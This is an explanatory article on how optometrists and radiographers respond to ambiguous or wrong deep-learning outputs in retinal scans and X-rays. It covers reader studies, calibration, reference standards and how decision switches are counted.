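# How optometrists and radiographers respond to ambiguous deep-learning outputs, and whether their decision switches follow the model's errors

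## The specialists, the images they read and the models that advise them

Optometrists examine eyes for disease. Radiographers take X-rays and other medical images and, with further training, interpret them. Both professions have begun to work with deep-learning models, programs that learn from thousands of labelled images to suggest a diagnosis for a new one. Suppose a radiographer concludes from X-rays of an injured arm that a bone is broken. The AI system then displays a message that the examination contains no evidence of pathology, with 99.3% certainty. The radiographer can keep the first diagnosis or give it up.

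This is a real case from a set of examinations that Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed to student and qualified radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. The patient had a fracture, so the model was wrong. For another patient in the set, the model gave the same verdict with 97.0% certainty and was right, so anyone relying only on the messages would have trusted the wrong verdict slightly more. A decision switch occurs when a reader changes a diagnosis after seeing the model's output. The question is whether readers switch more often when the model is right than when it is wrong.

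### Optometrists and radiographers

The UK has about 19,300 registered optometrists, according to *Profile of an optometrist* by the General Optical Council, which regulates the profession. Most work in the community, in high-street chains and independent practices. They test sight and look for disease that the patient may not have noticed. *Impact of optical coherence tomography on diagnostic decision‐making by UK community optometrists* (Jindal, Ctori and colleagues, 2019) describes them as the major provider of primary eye care and the source of the vast majority of referrals to hospital eye services. A community optometrist's reading of an image therefore mainly affects whether the patient goes to hospital, and how soon.

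Hospital optometrists work further along the same path. At Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, some read scans in medical retina clinics, which deal with diseases of the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) lists the four referral levels used there: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. The level depends mostly on the diagnosis. Dry macular degeneration, in which tissue at the centre of the retina wastes away, usually calls for a routine referral. Wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and leak, calls for an urgent one because patients can lose their sight quickly. A few small pockets of fluid on a scan can make the difference between a routine and an urgent referral.

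Diagnostic radiographers position the patient and take the images. Radiologists, who are doctors, traditionally wrote the formal diagnosis, but in the UK radiographers now do much of this work. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, define a reporting radiographer as a registered radiographer with postgraduate academic and clinical training to provide written diagnoses on images. A 2020 review of NHS diagnostics called for reporting radiographers to report half of all plain X-rays. Plain X-rays made up more than 23 million of the 44.7 million imaging examinations in the UK in the year to May 2019.

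In urgent care, a health professional usually looks at the X-ray and decides on treatment before the definitive radiology report is ready, according to NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to adopt. The report sometimes arrives after the patient has gone home. If the first reader missed a fracture, the patient may have to come back and can suffer further injury in the meantime. The report is meant to catch such mistakes, but it won't if the reporting radiographer drops a correct diagnosis of the fracture.

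### What is in a scan and in an X-ray examination

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) works like ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. It resolves details of about five thousandths of a millimetre in a living eye. The scans in the Moorfields research cover a block of tissue 6 mm by 6 mm and 2.3 mm deep, centred on the macula, the part of the retina that provides sharp colour vision. Each scan consists of 128 cross-sections spaced roughly 0.05 mm apart. A cross-section shows the retina edge-on as a stack of grey bands, and disease appears as a dark pocket, a bulge or a break in the bands.

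In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024), optometrists scrolled through the 128 slices with the arrow keys and paused where they liked, much as they do at work. They also saw a colour photograph of the retina and the patient's age, sex and visual acuity. Community optometrists may see less than this. The reports that Jindal and colleagues used contained seven slices of the macula and a map of its thickness, colour-coded against the machine's reference database.

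A skeletal radiograph is a flat image, and a crack that is obvious from the front can be invisible from the side, so an examination normally contains several views of one body part. The models in both radiography studies were trained on MURA, a public collection of 14,863 examinations of the arm, hand and shoulder, with 40,561 images, or about 2.7 per examination. In *MURA*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) gave each examination a single label, normal or abnormal, taken from the radiologist who read it at the time. The abnormal label covers more than fractures. When they checked 100 abnormal examinations, 53 showed fractures, 48 contained surgical hardware such as plates and screws, and 35 showed degenerative joint disease, with some showing more than one.

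### From image to verdict

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a single number, which a final step squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. Designers treat the result as a probability, here the probability that the image is abnormal. The network starts out knowing nothing about bones. During training it processes images with known labels, and for each one the training procedure charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the network's internal weights to bring the total down. (Rajpurkar and colleagues also weighted the penalty to compensate for unequal numbers of normal and abnormal images.)

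In MURA, the network gives each view a probability, and the program averages these and labels the examination abnormal if the average is above a threshold of 0.5. For example, if the three views in an invented examination score 0.90, 0.45 and 0.36, the average is 0.57 and the verdict is "abnormal", although two of the views fall below 0.5. If the first view had scored 0.60, the average would have been 0.47 and the verdict "normal". Both of the core radiography studies used a 152-layer network with this averaging rule and threshold.

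The retinal model from Moorfields and the AI company DeepMind has two networks. The first converts the raw scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, covering normal anatomy, signs of disease and imaging artefacts. It learned from 877 scans, each with only about three of its 128 slices labelled by hand. The second network, trained on 14,884 scans with known diagnoses, uses only this map to produce a referral suggestion and a probability for each of several diseases. One eye can have two diseases, so two of the probabilities can be high at once. On 997 new patients, the system's referral suggestions were wrong 5.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists working from the same scans.

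A single error rate doesn't separate missed disease from false alarms, so researchers use two figures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or model correctly calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly calls healthy. Suppose that 20 of 100 X-ray examinations show a fracture, and a model flags 16 of those 20 and, wrongly, 8 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%, and its specificity is 72/80, or 90%, but only 16 of its 24 "abnormal" verdicts, or two in three, are right. Lowering the threshold might raise the fractures it flags to 19 and the false alarms to 20, for a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%. Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing which kind of error to prefer. At a threshold of 0.5, the original MURA model reached a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 88.7% on 207 examinations, with the majority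 vote of three radiologists as the correct answer.

### What the reader sees

The simplest AI feedback is a diagnosis with a percentage, as in the message about the injured arm. Carmichael and colleagues showed the retinal model's probabilities as a horizontal bar chart, with one bar per diagnosis, so that a reader could see the second most likely diagnosis as well as the most likely.

A heatmap is a coloured layer over the image that marks the regions with most influence on the output. In the radiographers' version white marked the strongest regions and black marked those with no influence, so the reader saw a pale patch somewhere on the X-ray. The calculation behind the original MURA heatmaps gives an idea of what such a patch means. The last stage of the network before the verdict yields a set of coarse grids, f₁, f₂ and so on, each recording where in the image some learned pattern turned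 up. The network multiplies each pattern by a weight w when it computes the verdict. The heatmap reuses those weights:

M(X) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(X)

where X is the image. The program then stretches the result to the size of the X-ray. A bright patch therefore marks a place that pushed the verdict towards "abnormal" but carries no name for what is there. In the examples that Rajpurkar and colleagues printed, similar patches cover a displaced fracture, a set of surgical screws and a dense lesion in the head of the upper arm bone. The core radiography studies used a related method, known as GradCAM.

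A segmentation overlay labels each tissue and abnormal feature that the model has identified with a fixed colour, and it changes from slice to slice as the reader scrolls. In the display that Carmichael and colleagues used, light blue stood for fluid within the retina and dark blue for an epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of extra tissue on the retina's surface. A heatmap is a calculation about the model's output, whereas the overlay shows the map that the second retinal network uses as input. The people who marked up the training slices had instructions to colour any trace of a feature, however harmless, so a patch of dark blue can appear on the scan of an eye that the same system classifies as normal.

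### Reader studies

Researchers usually test the effect of such displays in a reader study. Clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases, some or all of them with help, and the researchers score the answers against a reference standard, the diagnosis that the study treats as correct. Jindal and colleagues ran a reader study without AI, in which the help was an OCT scan. Fifty community optometrists diagnosed 26 cases from a photograph of the back of the eye and another 26 from a photograph plus OCT. An expert panel had confirmed that the two sets of photographs were about equally hard. The optometrists got 62% right with the photograph alone and 80% with both.

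Jindal and colleagues compared different but matched cases. Researchers can instead show each reader the same case twice, first without help and then with it, to see directly whether the reader changes their mind. With either design, a fixed set of cases lets researchers include outputs that are rare in practice, which they need to do to study a good model's mistakes. However, readers see far more errors than they would at work, and no patient depends on their answers.

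The three core studies are all of this kind:

- Carmichael and colleagues gave 30 Moorfields optometrists 30 retinal cases, ten without AI, ten with the model's probabilities and ten with probabilities and overlays, and deliberately over-represented ambiguous and wrong outputs.
- In the 2024 study, Rainey and colleagues asked 12 reporting radiographers from the four UK nations to read 18 examinations each in the summer of 2022, first unaided, then with heatmaps and then with the model's verdict.
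- In the 2025 study, Rainey and colleagues took 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers through the same sequence between March and November 2021, with three examinations each from a pool of 21, on which the model was right 12 times.

The models are older than the experiments. The retinal system dates from 2018 and the MURA images from 2001 to 2012, so the studies are better evidence about how people respond to a model that is sometimes wrong than about how often current products make errors.

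### How far the tools are in use

Such software is now common in radiology. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026 with answers from every UK radiology department, 75% of departments use AI and 58% use it to help interpret images. Those figures cover all imaging, from stroke scans to prostate MRI, so the share with a tool for bone X-rays is presumably smaller. Among departments that use AI for interpretation, 13% reported a lighter workload and 15% a heavier one, so it has not saved much work so far. One radiologist complained of having to check the AI on acute stroke scans, often concluding that it was wrong, and then having to explain this in the report.

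In January 2025, NICE decided that NHS urgent care could use four AI products for detecting fractures (BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert) while their makers gather evidence for two years. NICE has since renumbered the guidance without changing the recommendations. The guidance permits use but does not show how widely the products are used. NICE also warns of over-reliance and suggests that professionals interpret the X-ray before looking at the AI result. Both radiography studies followed this order.

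AI is much less common in eye care. *Registrant Workforce and Perceptions Survey 2026* (Thurman, 2026) reports answers that the General Optical Council collected in March and April 2026 from 3,451 optometrists, dispensing opticians and students. Among those in work, 8% used AI to support diagnosis and 6% to interpret scans or results, while 60% (52% in hospitals) used it for none of the tasks listed. Only 11% of the council's registrants replied, and dispensing opticians do not diagnose eye disease, so the true rate among optometrists could differ somewhat. Of the respondents, 77% worried about the AI making errors, and 59% about their own ability to challenge or disagree with what it recommends.

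## When a model's output is ambiguous and when it is wrong

An optometrist who wants to challenge a model's recommendation needs some sign that it may be wrong. The obvious sign is ambiguity, such as two diagnoses with similar percentages, or a coloured overlay that doesn't fit the diagnosis beside it. But an ambiguous output can be right, and a wrong one can look perfectly clear. It helps to keep four things apart:

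- a contested case, on which experts with the same information disagree
- a spread output, which gives substantial probability to more than one answer
- a conflicting output, whose parts point to different answers
- a wrong output, which disagrees with the reference standard

Spread and conflicting outputs are both ambiguous. A contested case is contested whether or not anyone runs a model on it.

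### How the four come apart

Experts often disagree about a case. In the Moorfields research, four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the 997 test patients using the scan, a photograph and clinical notes. De Fauw and colleagues report that all eight agreed on only 63.5% of the cases, so they disagreed on about 364 patients. The model's referral suggestion was wrong for 55 of the 997. Assuming that the 63.5% refers to referral decisions, the model was right about at least 309 of the patients the experts disagreed on.

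A model's output can be ambiguous even when an expert would find the scan easy to read. In one Moorfields patient, cloudiness in the eye weakened the signal in part of the scan, and some copies of the network marked a partial-thickness macular hole, a defect in the centre of the retina, where there was none. The combined output was then split between a normal eye and a routine referral. De Fauw and colleagues class this as an obvious failure that a clinician could discard after looking at the segmentation map.

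A conflicting output can still contain the right diagnosis. Carmichael and colleagues included an eye that the model correctly classified as normal, although the overlay marked traces of a membrane. An unambiguous output can also be wrong, such as the result of "no pathology" at 99.3% for the patient with the injured arm.

The four can also overlap. An 84-year-old man at Moorfields had geographic atrophy, the loss of retinal tissue that marks late dry macular degeneration. New blood vessels sometimes grow in such eyes without obvious signs, so doctors find these cases difficult too. The model identified the atrophy correctly, but it also gave new vessels a high enough probability to suggest an urgent referral, when the reference standard was a routine one.

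Carmichael and colleagues chose their 30 cases so that 20% had wrong outputs and 40% had ambiguous ones, or 18 cases in all. A consultant separately judged half of the 30 to be clinically ambiguous from the scan, so at least three of the 18 wrong or ambiguous outputs must have been for eyes that the consultant found clear. In the results, however, the researchers count three wrong outputs in every ten cases with AI, not two. The most likely explanation is that one of the four ambiguous outputs in each ten also had a leading diagnosis that disagreed with the standard. To score an output spread across several diagnoses, researchers have to pick one, usually the most probable.

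### From scan to map

The first network in the retinal model takes in nine neighbouring slices and computes 15 probabilities, one for each class, for every point in the middle slice. The finished map keeps only one label per point, presumably the most probable. If the network gave a point a 52% probability of being fluid and a 46% probability of being normal retina, the map would record fluid, just as it would if the probability of fluid were 99%.

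To preserve some of that doubt, De Fauw and colleagues trained five copies of the network. The copies share a design but started from different random weights and were trained on the scans in different orders. Each produces its own map, and the maps agree where the image is clear but can differ where it is ambiguous.

The disagreement between maps worked well as a warning when the researchers tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, which show the retina with higher contrast. The copies wrongly marked extra retinal layers in these unfamiliar images, and their five maps differed strongly. The model's referral suggestions were wrong for 46.6% of 116 patients. Five retina specialists, who also had photographs and notes, each made two to four errors on the same patients. After the researchers retrained the first network with 152 scans from the new machine, the model made four errors,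 and its five maps agreed on most structures.

A model's uncertainty is not always high where it makes a mistake. *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of Anatomy Segmentation for Anomaly Detection in Retinal OCT* (2019) describes a different segmentation model that labelled large areas of fluid as background with high confidence, probably because those areas were dark or lacked visible edges. Its uncertainty was high around the fluid, so a reader who checked only the uncertain points would have looked at the edge of the fluid and skipped the mislabelled middle.

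Researchers can put a number on this kind of doubt. Shiihara, Sonoda and colleagues (2023), in *Wayfinding artificial intelligence to detect clinically meaningful spots of retinal diseases*, used a network that locates the boundaries between retinal layers. In each column of the image, it spreads a total probability of 1 over 512 possible depths for a given boundary. The researchers then computed the entropy:

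H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability that the boundary lies at depth z. If all the probability falls on one depth, H is 0. If it falls evenly on n depths, H is log n, so it grows as the probability spreads out. The average was 1.76 in 189 normal eyes and 2.06 in 111 diseased ones. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to an even spread over about six depths in a normal eye and eight in a diseased one.

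The difference is small but fairly consistent. In a random pair of one normal and one diseased image, the diseased image would have the higher entropy more than nine times in ten. For abnormalities at the innermost boundary, where epiretinal membranes form, the abnormal image would have the higher entropy only 59% of the time, which is little better than chance. Even so, an entropy map led doctors to a membrane they had overlooked in a 78-year-old man during three years of treatment for wet macular degeneration. Ambiguity in a segmentation is therefore a reason to look at a spot again, though a lack of ambiguity is weak evidence that nothing is there.

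### From map to diagnosis

The second network's only input is a coarser version of the map, with 43 slices instead of 128, so a feature that appears on a single slice could shrink or disappear. If the first network has labelled a pocket of fluid as normal retina, the second cannot detect the error.

The model outputs 14 numbers. Four are the probabilities of the referral levels, which add up to 100%. The other ten are separate probabilities for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the eye has new blood vessels or geographic atrophy. Each of these can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, whatever the others are, so two tall bars on the chart can mean that the eye has one disease or the other, or both. They can also be signs of a single disease, because geographic atrophy and drusen (deposits beneath the retina) both occur in dry macular degeneration. Carmichael and colleagues asked their optometrists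 for the single most probable diagnosis, so they had to work out which of these the bars meant.

The second network also has five copies. Each processes all five maps, and the program averages the resulting 25 sets of probabilities. Averaging improves accuracy but hides the source of the uncertainty. Suppose two of the five maps contain a small pocket of fluid, and the second network gives wet macular degeneration a probability of 90% when the pocket is there and 10% when it isn't. The average is (2 × 90% + 3 × 10%) / 5, or 42%. The bar would look the same if all 25 outputs were 42%. But when the maps differ, a reader may be able to resolve the uncertainty by examining the pocket on the scan. When the maps agree and every output is 42%, the visible features probably fit more than one disease, and the reader needs other information, such as the patient's history.

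De Fauw and colleagues built a viewer in which a clinician could flip through the five maps and see where they differed. Carmichael and colleagues displayed an average of the five, so their optometrists could not see the differences directly.

### An ambiguous list and a confident one

The referral levels are the easiest place to see the difference between a spread output and a confident one, because they add up to 100%. Here are two invented outputs for the same patient:

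| Referral level | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 46% | 93% |
| Semi-urgent | 6% | 3% |
| Routine | 41% | 3% |
| Observation only | 7% | 1% |

Outputs A and B both lead to the suggestion "urgent". A has an entropy of 1.08 and B 0.32, on a scale from 0 (complete confidence) to 1.39 (an even split between the four levels). If the patient needs an urgent referral, both suggestions are right, and A has at worst made the reader hesitate. If a routine referral is correct, both are wrong, but only a reader of A could tell that routine was a serious candidate. The logarithmic penalty used in training is therefore lower for A (0.9) than for B (3.5).

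No natural cutoff separates an ambiguous list of diagnoses from a clear one. Carmichael and colleagues counted an output as ambiguous if the model gave more than one diagnosis a high probability, so it is debatable whether a 60–30 split qualifies. Some newer systems apply a cutoff automatically and withhold a result. Ophthalmology 360's *AI-OCT reduces false-positive referrals for diabetic macular edema* describes a model for detecting macular swelling in people with diabetes, which marked 4.4% of scans as uncertain and another 7.2% as ungradable. Such a label can send an output with no clear leading diagnosis to a human reader, but it would not flag a confident mistake.

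### Two wrong X-ray verdicts

A yes-or-no model always reports the more probable of two verdicts, so its stated confidence can't fall below 50%. The radiograph model missed a fracture when it reported no pathology in the injured arm with 99.3% certainty, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.7%. Rainey and colleagues also show the opposite mistake, in which the model reported pathology with 65.24% certainty in a patient who had no fracture, leaving 34.76% for the correct verdict. Many people would call this second output ambiguous, but nobody would call the first one ambiguous, even though it was also wrong.

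The researchers also illustrate two correct verdicts, an abnormal examination at 83.6% and a normal one at 97.0%. A radiographer who accepted every verdict above 90% and reversed the rest would be wrong about the missed fracture and the abnormal examination at 83.6%. She would get two of the four examinations right, the same number as if she had accepted every verdict. These examples show that a verdict with a high percentage can be wrong and one with a lower percentage can be right, but they were hand-picked and can't show how confidence and correctness were related across all 21 examinations.

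The usual standard for such percentages is calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of 200 verdicts at 90%, about 180 are correct. Calibration is a property of a large group of outputs. At 99.3% confidence, even a well-calibrated model is wrong about seven times in a thousand, and the injured arm could have been one of those errors.

That excuse is less plausible given that the model was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. A well-calibrated model would be expected to make nine errors if its average stated confidence were about 57%, but the four printed percentages average 86%. A program that always answered "no pathology" would also have been right on 12 of the 21. Rainey and colleagues say that the model had performed well on its laboratory test images but poorly on these, which came from patients at an Australian hospital.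 A model that is well calibrated on one collection of images may not be on another.

Calibration is also not enough by itself. Nine of the 21 examinations showed pathology, so a program that gave all 21 a 43% probability of being abnormal would be almost perfectly calibrated for this set but useless for telling abnormal examinations from normal ones.

Developers sometimes give up calibration on purpose. De Fauw and colleagues call the averaged outputs of their model "pseudo-probabilities" and adjust them with the formula

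p = aq / (aq + (1 − a)(1 − q))

where q is the averaged output, p is the adjusted one and a is a constant chosen for each disease. They set a so that a cut-off of 50% gives the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. With a = 0.8, for instance, an output of 30% becomes 63%, and anything that started above 20% now counts as a yes. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the model separates diseased from healthy eyes exactly as well as before, even though every percentage is different. A model can therefore have an excellent record at telling patients apart and still display percentages that no one should read as frequencies. Carmichael and colleagues describe the bars they displayed as raw outputs, so their readers presumably saw figures without this adjustment.

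### What counts as the right answer

To call any of these outputs wrong, researchers need a reference standard, and the studies use different ones.

For referral decisions, De Fauw and colleagues used each patient's later records to establish the final diagnosis and the referral that would have been best given that diagnosis. This is probably the strongest standard of the group, because later records often resolve what a scan leaves uncertain. However, the researchers excluded scans they could not assign a diagnosis, so the 5.5% error rate may leave out the hardest cases. The records also contain information that nobody had on the day of the scan, so a reader or model can be wrong without having missed anything in the image.

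Carmichael and colleagues used the diagnosis an ophthalmologist made when examining the patient face to face. The ophthalmologist had access to much information that a scan doesn't contain. But the diagnosis was one person's opinion, and a practical one. An ophthalmologist who sees a harmless trace of membrane may well write "normal" because nothing needs to be done about it.

In their study of student and qualified radiographers, Rainey and colleagues read three to five written reports by radiologists and reporting radiographers for each examination, and took the consensus on whether there was a fracture. Having several readers protects against one person's mistake, but all of them would miss a fracture too faint to show on any of the images.

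This standard is also narrower than the model's training labels, which covered more than fractures. For an arthritic hand without a fracture, a verdict of "pathology" would agree with the training labels but count as an error in the study. It is unclear whether any of the nine errors arose this way.

A fourth option is to treat the participants' majority view as the correct answer. De Fauw and colleagues used this "silver standard" to score most individual diagnoses, as opposed to referrals, by taking the majority vote of the eight experts who were being compared with the model. The researchers point out that this biases the comparison against the model, because each expert had a vote and the model had none. It also makes a lone dissenter wrong, even one who spotted something the others missed. If five experts report a membrane and three don't, a model that reports none is scored as wrong.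 If two of the five changed their minds, the same output for the same eye would be scored as right.

### From disagreement to error

With standards like these, a model that disagrees with the standard isn't necessarily wrong, and even if it is, someone who follows it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The first assumption, that the model and the standard measure the same thing, does not strictly hold for the retinal overlay. The overlay marks every trace of a feature, whereas the face-to-face diagnosis normally includes only disease that matters to the patient. Carmichael and colleagues accept that both "epiretinal membrane" and "normal" can be reasonable answers for an eye with a trace of membrane. A reader scored as wrong for naming the membrane has applied a lower threshold than the standard and may still have read the scan correctly.

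The standard could be mistaken even if the question is the same. The 84-year-old man with geographic atrophy is a possible example. The model's map showed material beneath his retina that, according to De Fauw and colleagues, suggests earlier growth of new vessels. The standard called for a routine referral, which may have been right because old vessels don't necessarily need urgent treatment, but the material was a visible reason to suggest an urgent one.

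Suppose that a model gives the wrong yes-or-no answer for 50 of 1,000 patients and the standard for 20, and that the errors are independent. They will disagree about 68 patients, and the model will be right about 19 of those, or 28%. Both will be wrong about one other patient, which the study will record as a success. If the model improves until it is also wrong about only 20 patients, the standard will be at fault in half of the disagreements. So as the model's accuracy approaches the standard's, it becomes harder to infer from a disagreement which of them is wrong. In reality the errors aren't independent, since both tend to fail on difficult cases, but the problem remains for a good model.

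A reader who gives the same wrong answer as the model may not have followed it. Both can misread a misleading scan independently, and only a comparison with the answer the reader would have given without help can show whether the model influenced them. Following a wrong output can also be reasonable. If a model has been right in 95 of 100 similar cases and the scan is unclear, accepting its suggestion may be the best policy, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

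The mistake may also have no consequences. At Moorfields, geographic atrophy and uncomplicated central serous retinopathy, a build-up of fluid beneath the retina, both lead to a routine referral, so a reader who confuses them will still refer the patient correctly. De Fauw and colleagues tried to reflect the differing consequences of referral errors with penalty points. For patients with new blood vessels, the points roughly equalled the weeks of delay before treatment, up to 100 for a patient who would not be called back.

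If several specialists found a fracture and the model reported a normal arm at 99.3%, the simplest explanation is that the model missed it. It is least clear whether the model is wrong when disease is mild or borderline, which is also when ambiguous outputs are most likely.

### One set of outputs, two standards

A later test of the Moorfields model, now named Octane, shows how much can depend on the reference standard. The test ran alongside HERMES, a British trial of a system for sending scans from community optometrists to hospital specialists for remote review. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) ran the model on patients' scans and compared its suggestions with a reference standard (*Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*).

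They could do so for only 204 of the 396 patients. The model supported machines from two manufacturers, and 30% of the images from those machines had an unsuitable size or format. The results therefore describe about half of the patients, who came from 17 of the 29 participating practices.

In the main analysis, human assessors judged whether each patient needed a hospital referral, and their clinical judgement was the standard for the model. The model's sensitivity was 96.4%, so it rarely missed a patient who needed a referral. Its specificity was 20.0% (95% confidence interval 8.4% to 36.9%), which means it suggested a referral for four out of five patients who didn't need one.

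After seeing the data, the researchers ran a second analysis with a standard built on the model's own preset referral rules. Now every referral that the model suggested was correct, as were 69.2% of its suggestions not to refer. The percentages and confidence intervals of both analyses fit the following counts, worked out here from the published figures:

| Model's suggestion | Clinical standard | Model's own referral rules |
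|---|---|---|
| Referral, needed | 163 | 191 |
| Referral, not needed | 28 | 0 |
| No referral, but needed | 6 | 4 |
| No referral, not needed | 7 | 9 |

On these counts, the same outputs for the same scans were wrong for 34 patients by the clinical standard and for four by the model's own rules.

Part of the explanation is that the assessors took account of the patient's clinical history and preferences, while the model had only the scan. The two standards also seem to set different thresholds for a referral. In the scheme De Fauw and colleagues used to train the model, "observation only" meant that none of the listed kinds of disease was present, and most mild conditions fell under "routine". Hospital doctors can be stricter about what needs a referral. In *Implementing a teleophthalmology referral platform in routine practice*, which reports interviews from HERMES, an ophthalmologist complained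 about referrals for only a single epiretinal membrane or a very mild lamellar hole, a partial defect at the centre of the retina. If many of the 28 unneeded referrals were of this type, the model detected real features that the assessors considered unimportant. This is only a plausible reading, because the published summary doesn't break the referrals down by disease.

The second analysis does not vindicate the model. Agreement with its own rules shows that the software does what its designers intended, but an unnecessary trip to hospital doesn't help the patient, and it uses up a clinic appointment. By the clinical standard, the model was right about 170 of the 204 patients, and referring everybody would have been right about 169.

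Specificity was low, but it could be quite different in an ordinary high-street population. An optometrist had already suspected retinal disease in all of these patients, so only about 35 didn't need a referral, and their eyes were presumably among the harder ones to recognise as healthy.

The choice of standard mattered less for urgency. Among patients who needed a referral, the model chose the wrong urgency for 14.8% and the human assessors for 2.8%. By its own rules, the model was still wrong more often than the hospital experts (9.4% against 1.6%), and in a separate comparison it had the same error rate as the community optometrists (22.7%). Its sensitivity in naming the disease was 68.1% by the clinical standard and 82.6% by the rules. A considerable share of its errors were therefore still errors under the rules, the standard most favourable to it.

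A narrower question leaves less room for this kind of dispute. The model for diabetic macular swelling has to detect only one condition. Researchers led from the Chinese University of Hong Kong first ran it silently in clinics on 603 patients, and HealthDay's *AI OCT based system noninferior for diabetic macular edema detection* reports a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 90.7%. The patients, disease and software all differ from those in HERMES, so the gap in specificity can't be attributed to the question alone. But a scan can largely show whether an eye has diabetic macular swelling, while whether someone should go to hospital depends partly on information that isn't in any scan.

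## What counts as a decision switch and how to count it

A decision switch occurs when a reader changes their diagnosis of a case after seeing the model's output, so researchers can identify one only by comparing that reader's diagnoses from before and after the output appeared. Judged against the reference standard, a switch is corrective if it goes from a wrong diagnosis to the right one and harmful if it goes from the right diagnosis to a wrong one.

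Whether a switch counts as corrective or harmful depends on the reference standard, so the classification is only as reliable as that standard. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In one of two sessions, the students gave a diagnosis, saw a model's output and answered again. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees could clearly classify 27 of the 50 images as showing osteoarthritis or not, and the students switched their answers 101 times on those images. According to the labels in the images' original public dataset, 68 switches were corrective and 33 harmful, compared with 61 and 40 according to the panel's labels. The total was the same under both sets of labels because it depends only on the students' answers.

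### Changes that are not switches

Many published figures about changed minds do not count decision switches. Carmichael and colleagues compared optometrists' answers on cases with AI to their answers on other cases without it. This comparison can show a difference in accuracy, but it records no changes of diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues (2025) collected answers before and after the AI feedback, but they inferred the direction of the switches by subtracting one group average from the other. If a group reads 100 examinations and its accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, it could have made five corrective switches and no harmful ones, or 25 corrective and 20 harmful.

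A majority vote can also hide switches by individual readers. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) treats the majority vote of several pathologists as a single decision, before and after AI advice. If all five pathologists on a panel vote for cancer before the advice and three vote for it after, two people have switched but the panel's decision is the same.

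A reader's stated willingness to change a diagnosis is weaker evidence of a switch than a second diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues (2024) asked reporting radiographers whether the AI feedback would have changed their minds. They answered "yes" in 2 readings, "maybe" in 35 and "no" in 179. The number of switches could be anywhere from 2 to 37 in 216 readings, depending on how many "maybes" are counted, and no one can score a "maybe" as corrective or harmful.

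Readers can also reconsider and keep their answer. The 2025 questionnaire included the option "No, but it did make me reconsider my initial decision". A radiographer who ticks it may have looked at the wrist again and become less sure. That doubt could matter to the patient if it leads to a second opinion, but the diagnosis hasn't switched. Researchers can measure the doubt separately by asking for a confidence rating both times, as Baltay and colleagues did.

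The number of switches also depends on which two answers are compared. In both radiography studies, readers saw a heatmap first and the model's verdict later. A reader might answer "fracture" at first, change to "normal" after the heatmap, and return to "fracture" after the verdict. That is two switches if each answer is compared with the one before it, but none if only the first and last are compared.

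### Chances to be corrected and chances to be misled

A count of switches is weak evidence of how well the reader used the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. Eight reported how often participants changed their answer and eight reported how often they agreed with the AI, but neither measure takes into account whether the advice was right.

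For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the first answer, the model's output and the final answer can each be right or wrong. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the eight combinations and the names that different researchers give them. The last column here shows how a study would label each one if it ignored the first answer:

| First answer | Model | Final answer | What the reader did | Label from the final answer alone |
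|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a correction | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed a correction | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted an error | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Left a shared right answer | Under-reliance |
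| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared wrong answer | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Left a shared wrong answer | Appropriate reliance |

The first two rows are the chances to be corrected, and the third and fourth are the chances to be misled. They give two rates:

corrective rate = corrective switches / cases where the reader began wrong and the model was right

harmful rate = harmful switches / cases where the reader began right and the model was wrong

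Each numerator includes only switches from the cases in its own denominator. A reader can also abandon an answer after seeing that the model's output matches it, as in the sixth and eighth rows. These are switches too, but they go against the model's output and need a separate count.

Two common measures of appropriate reliance are based on these rates. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call the corrective rate "relative AI reliance". Their "relative self-reliance" is the share of misleading outputs that the reader resists, or one minus the harmful rate. Both would be 1 for a reader who always judged the advice correctly. The measures leave out the four combinations in which the model agrees with the reader's first answer, because if the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the reader relied on the model or on their own judgement.

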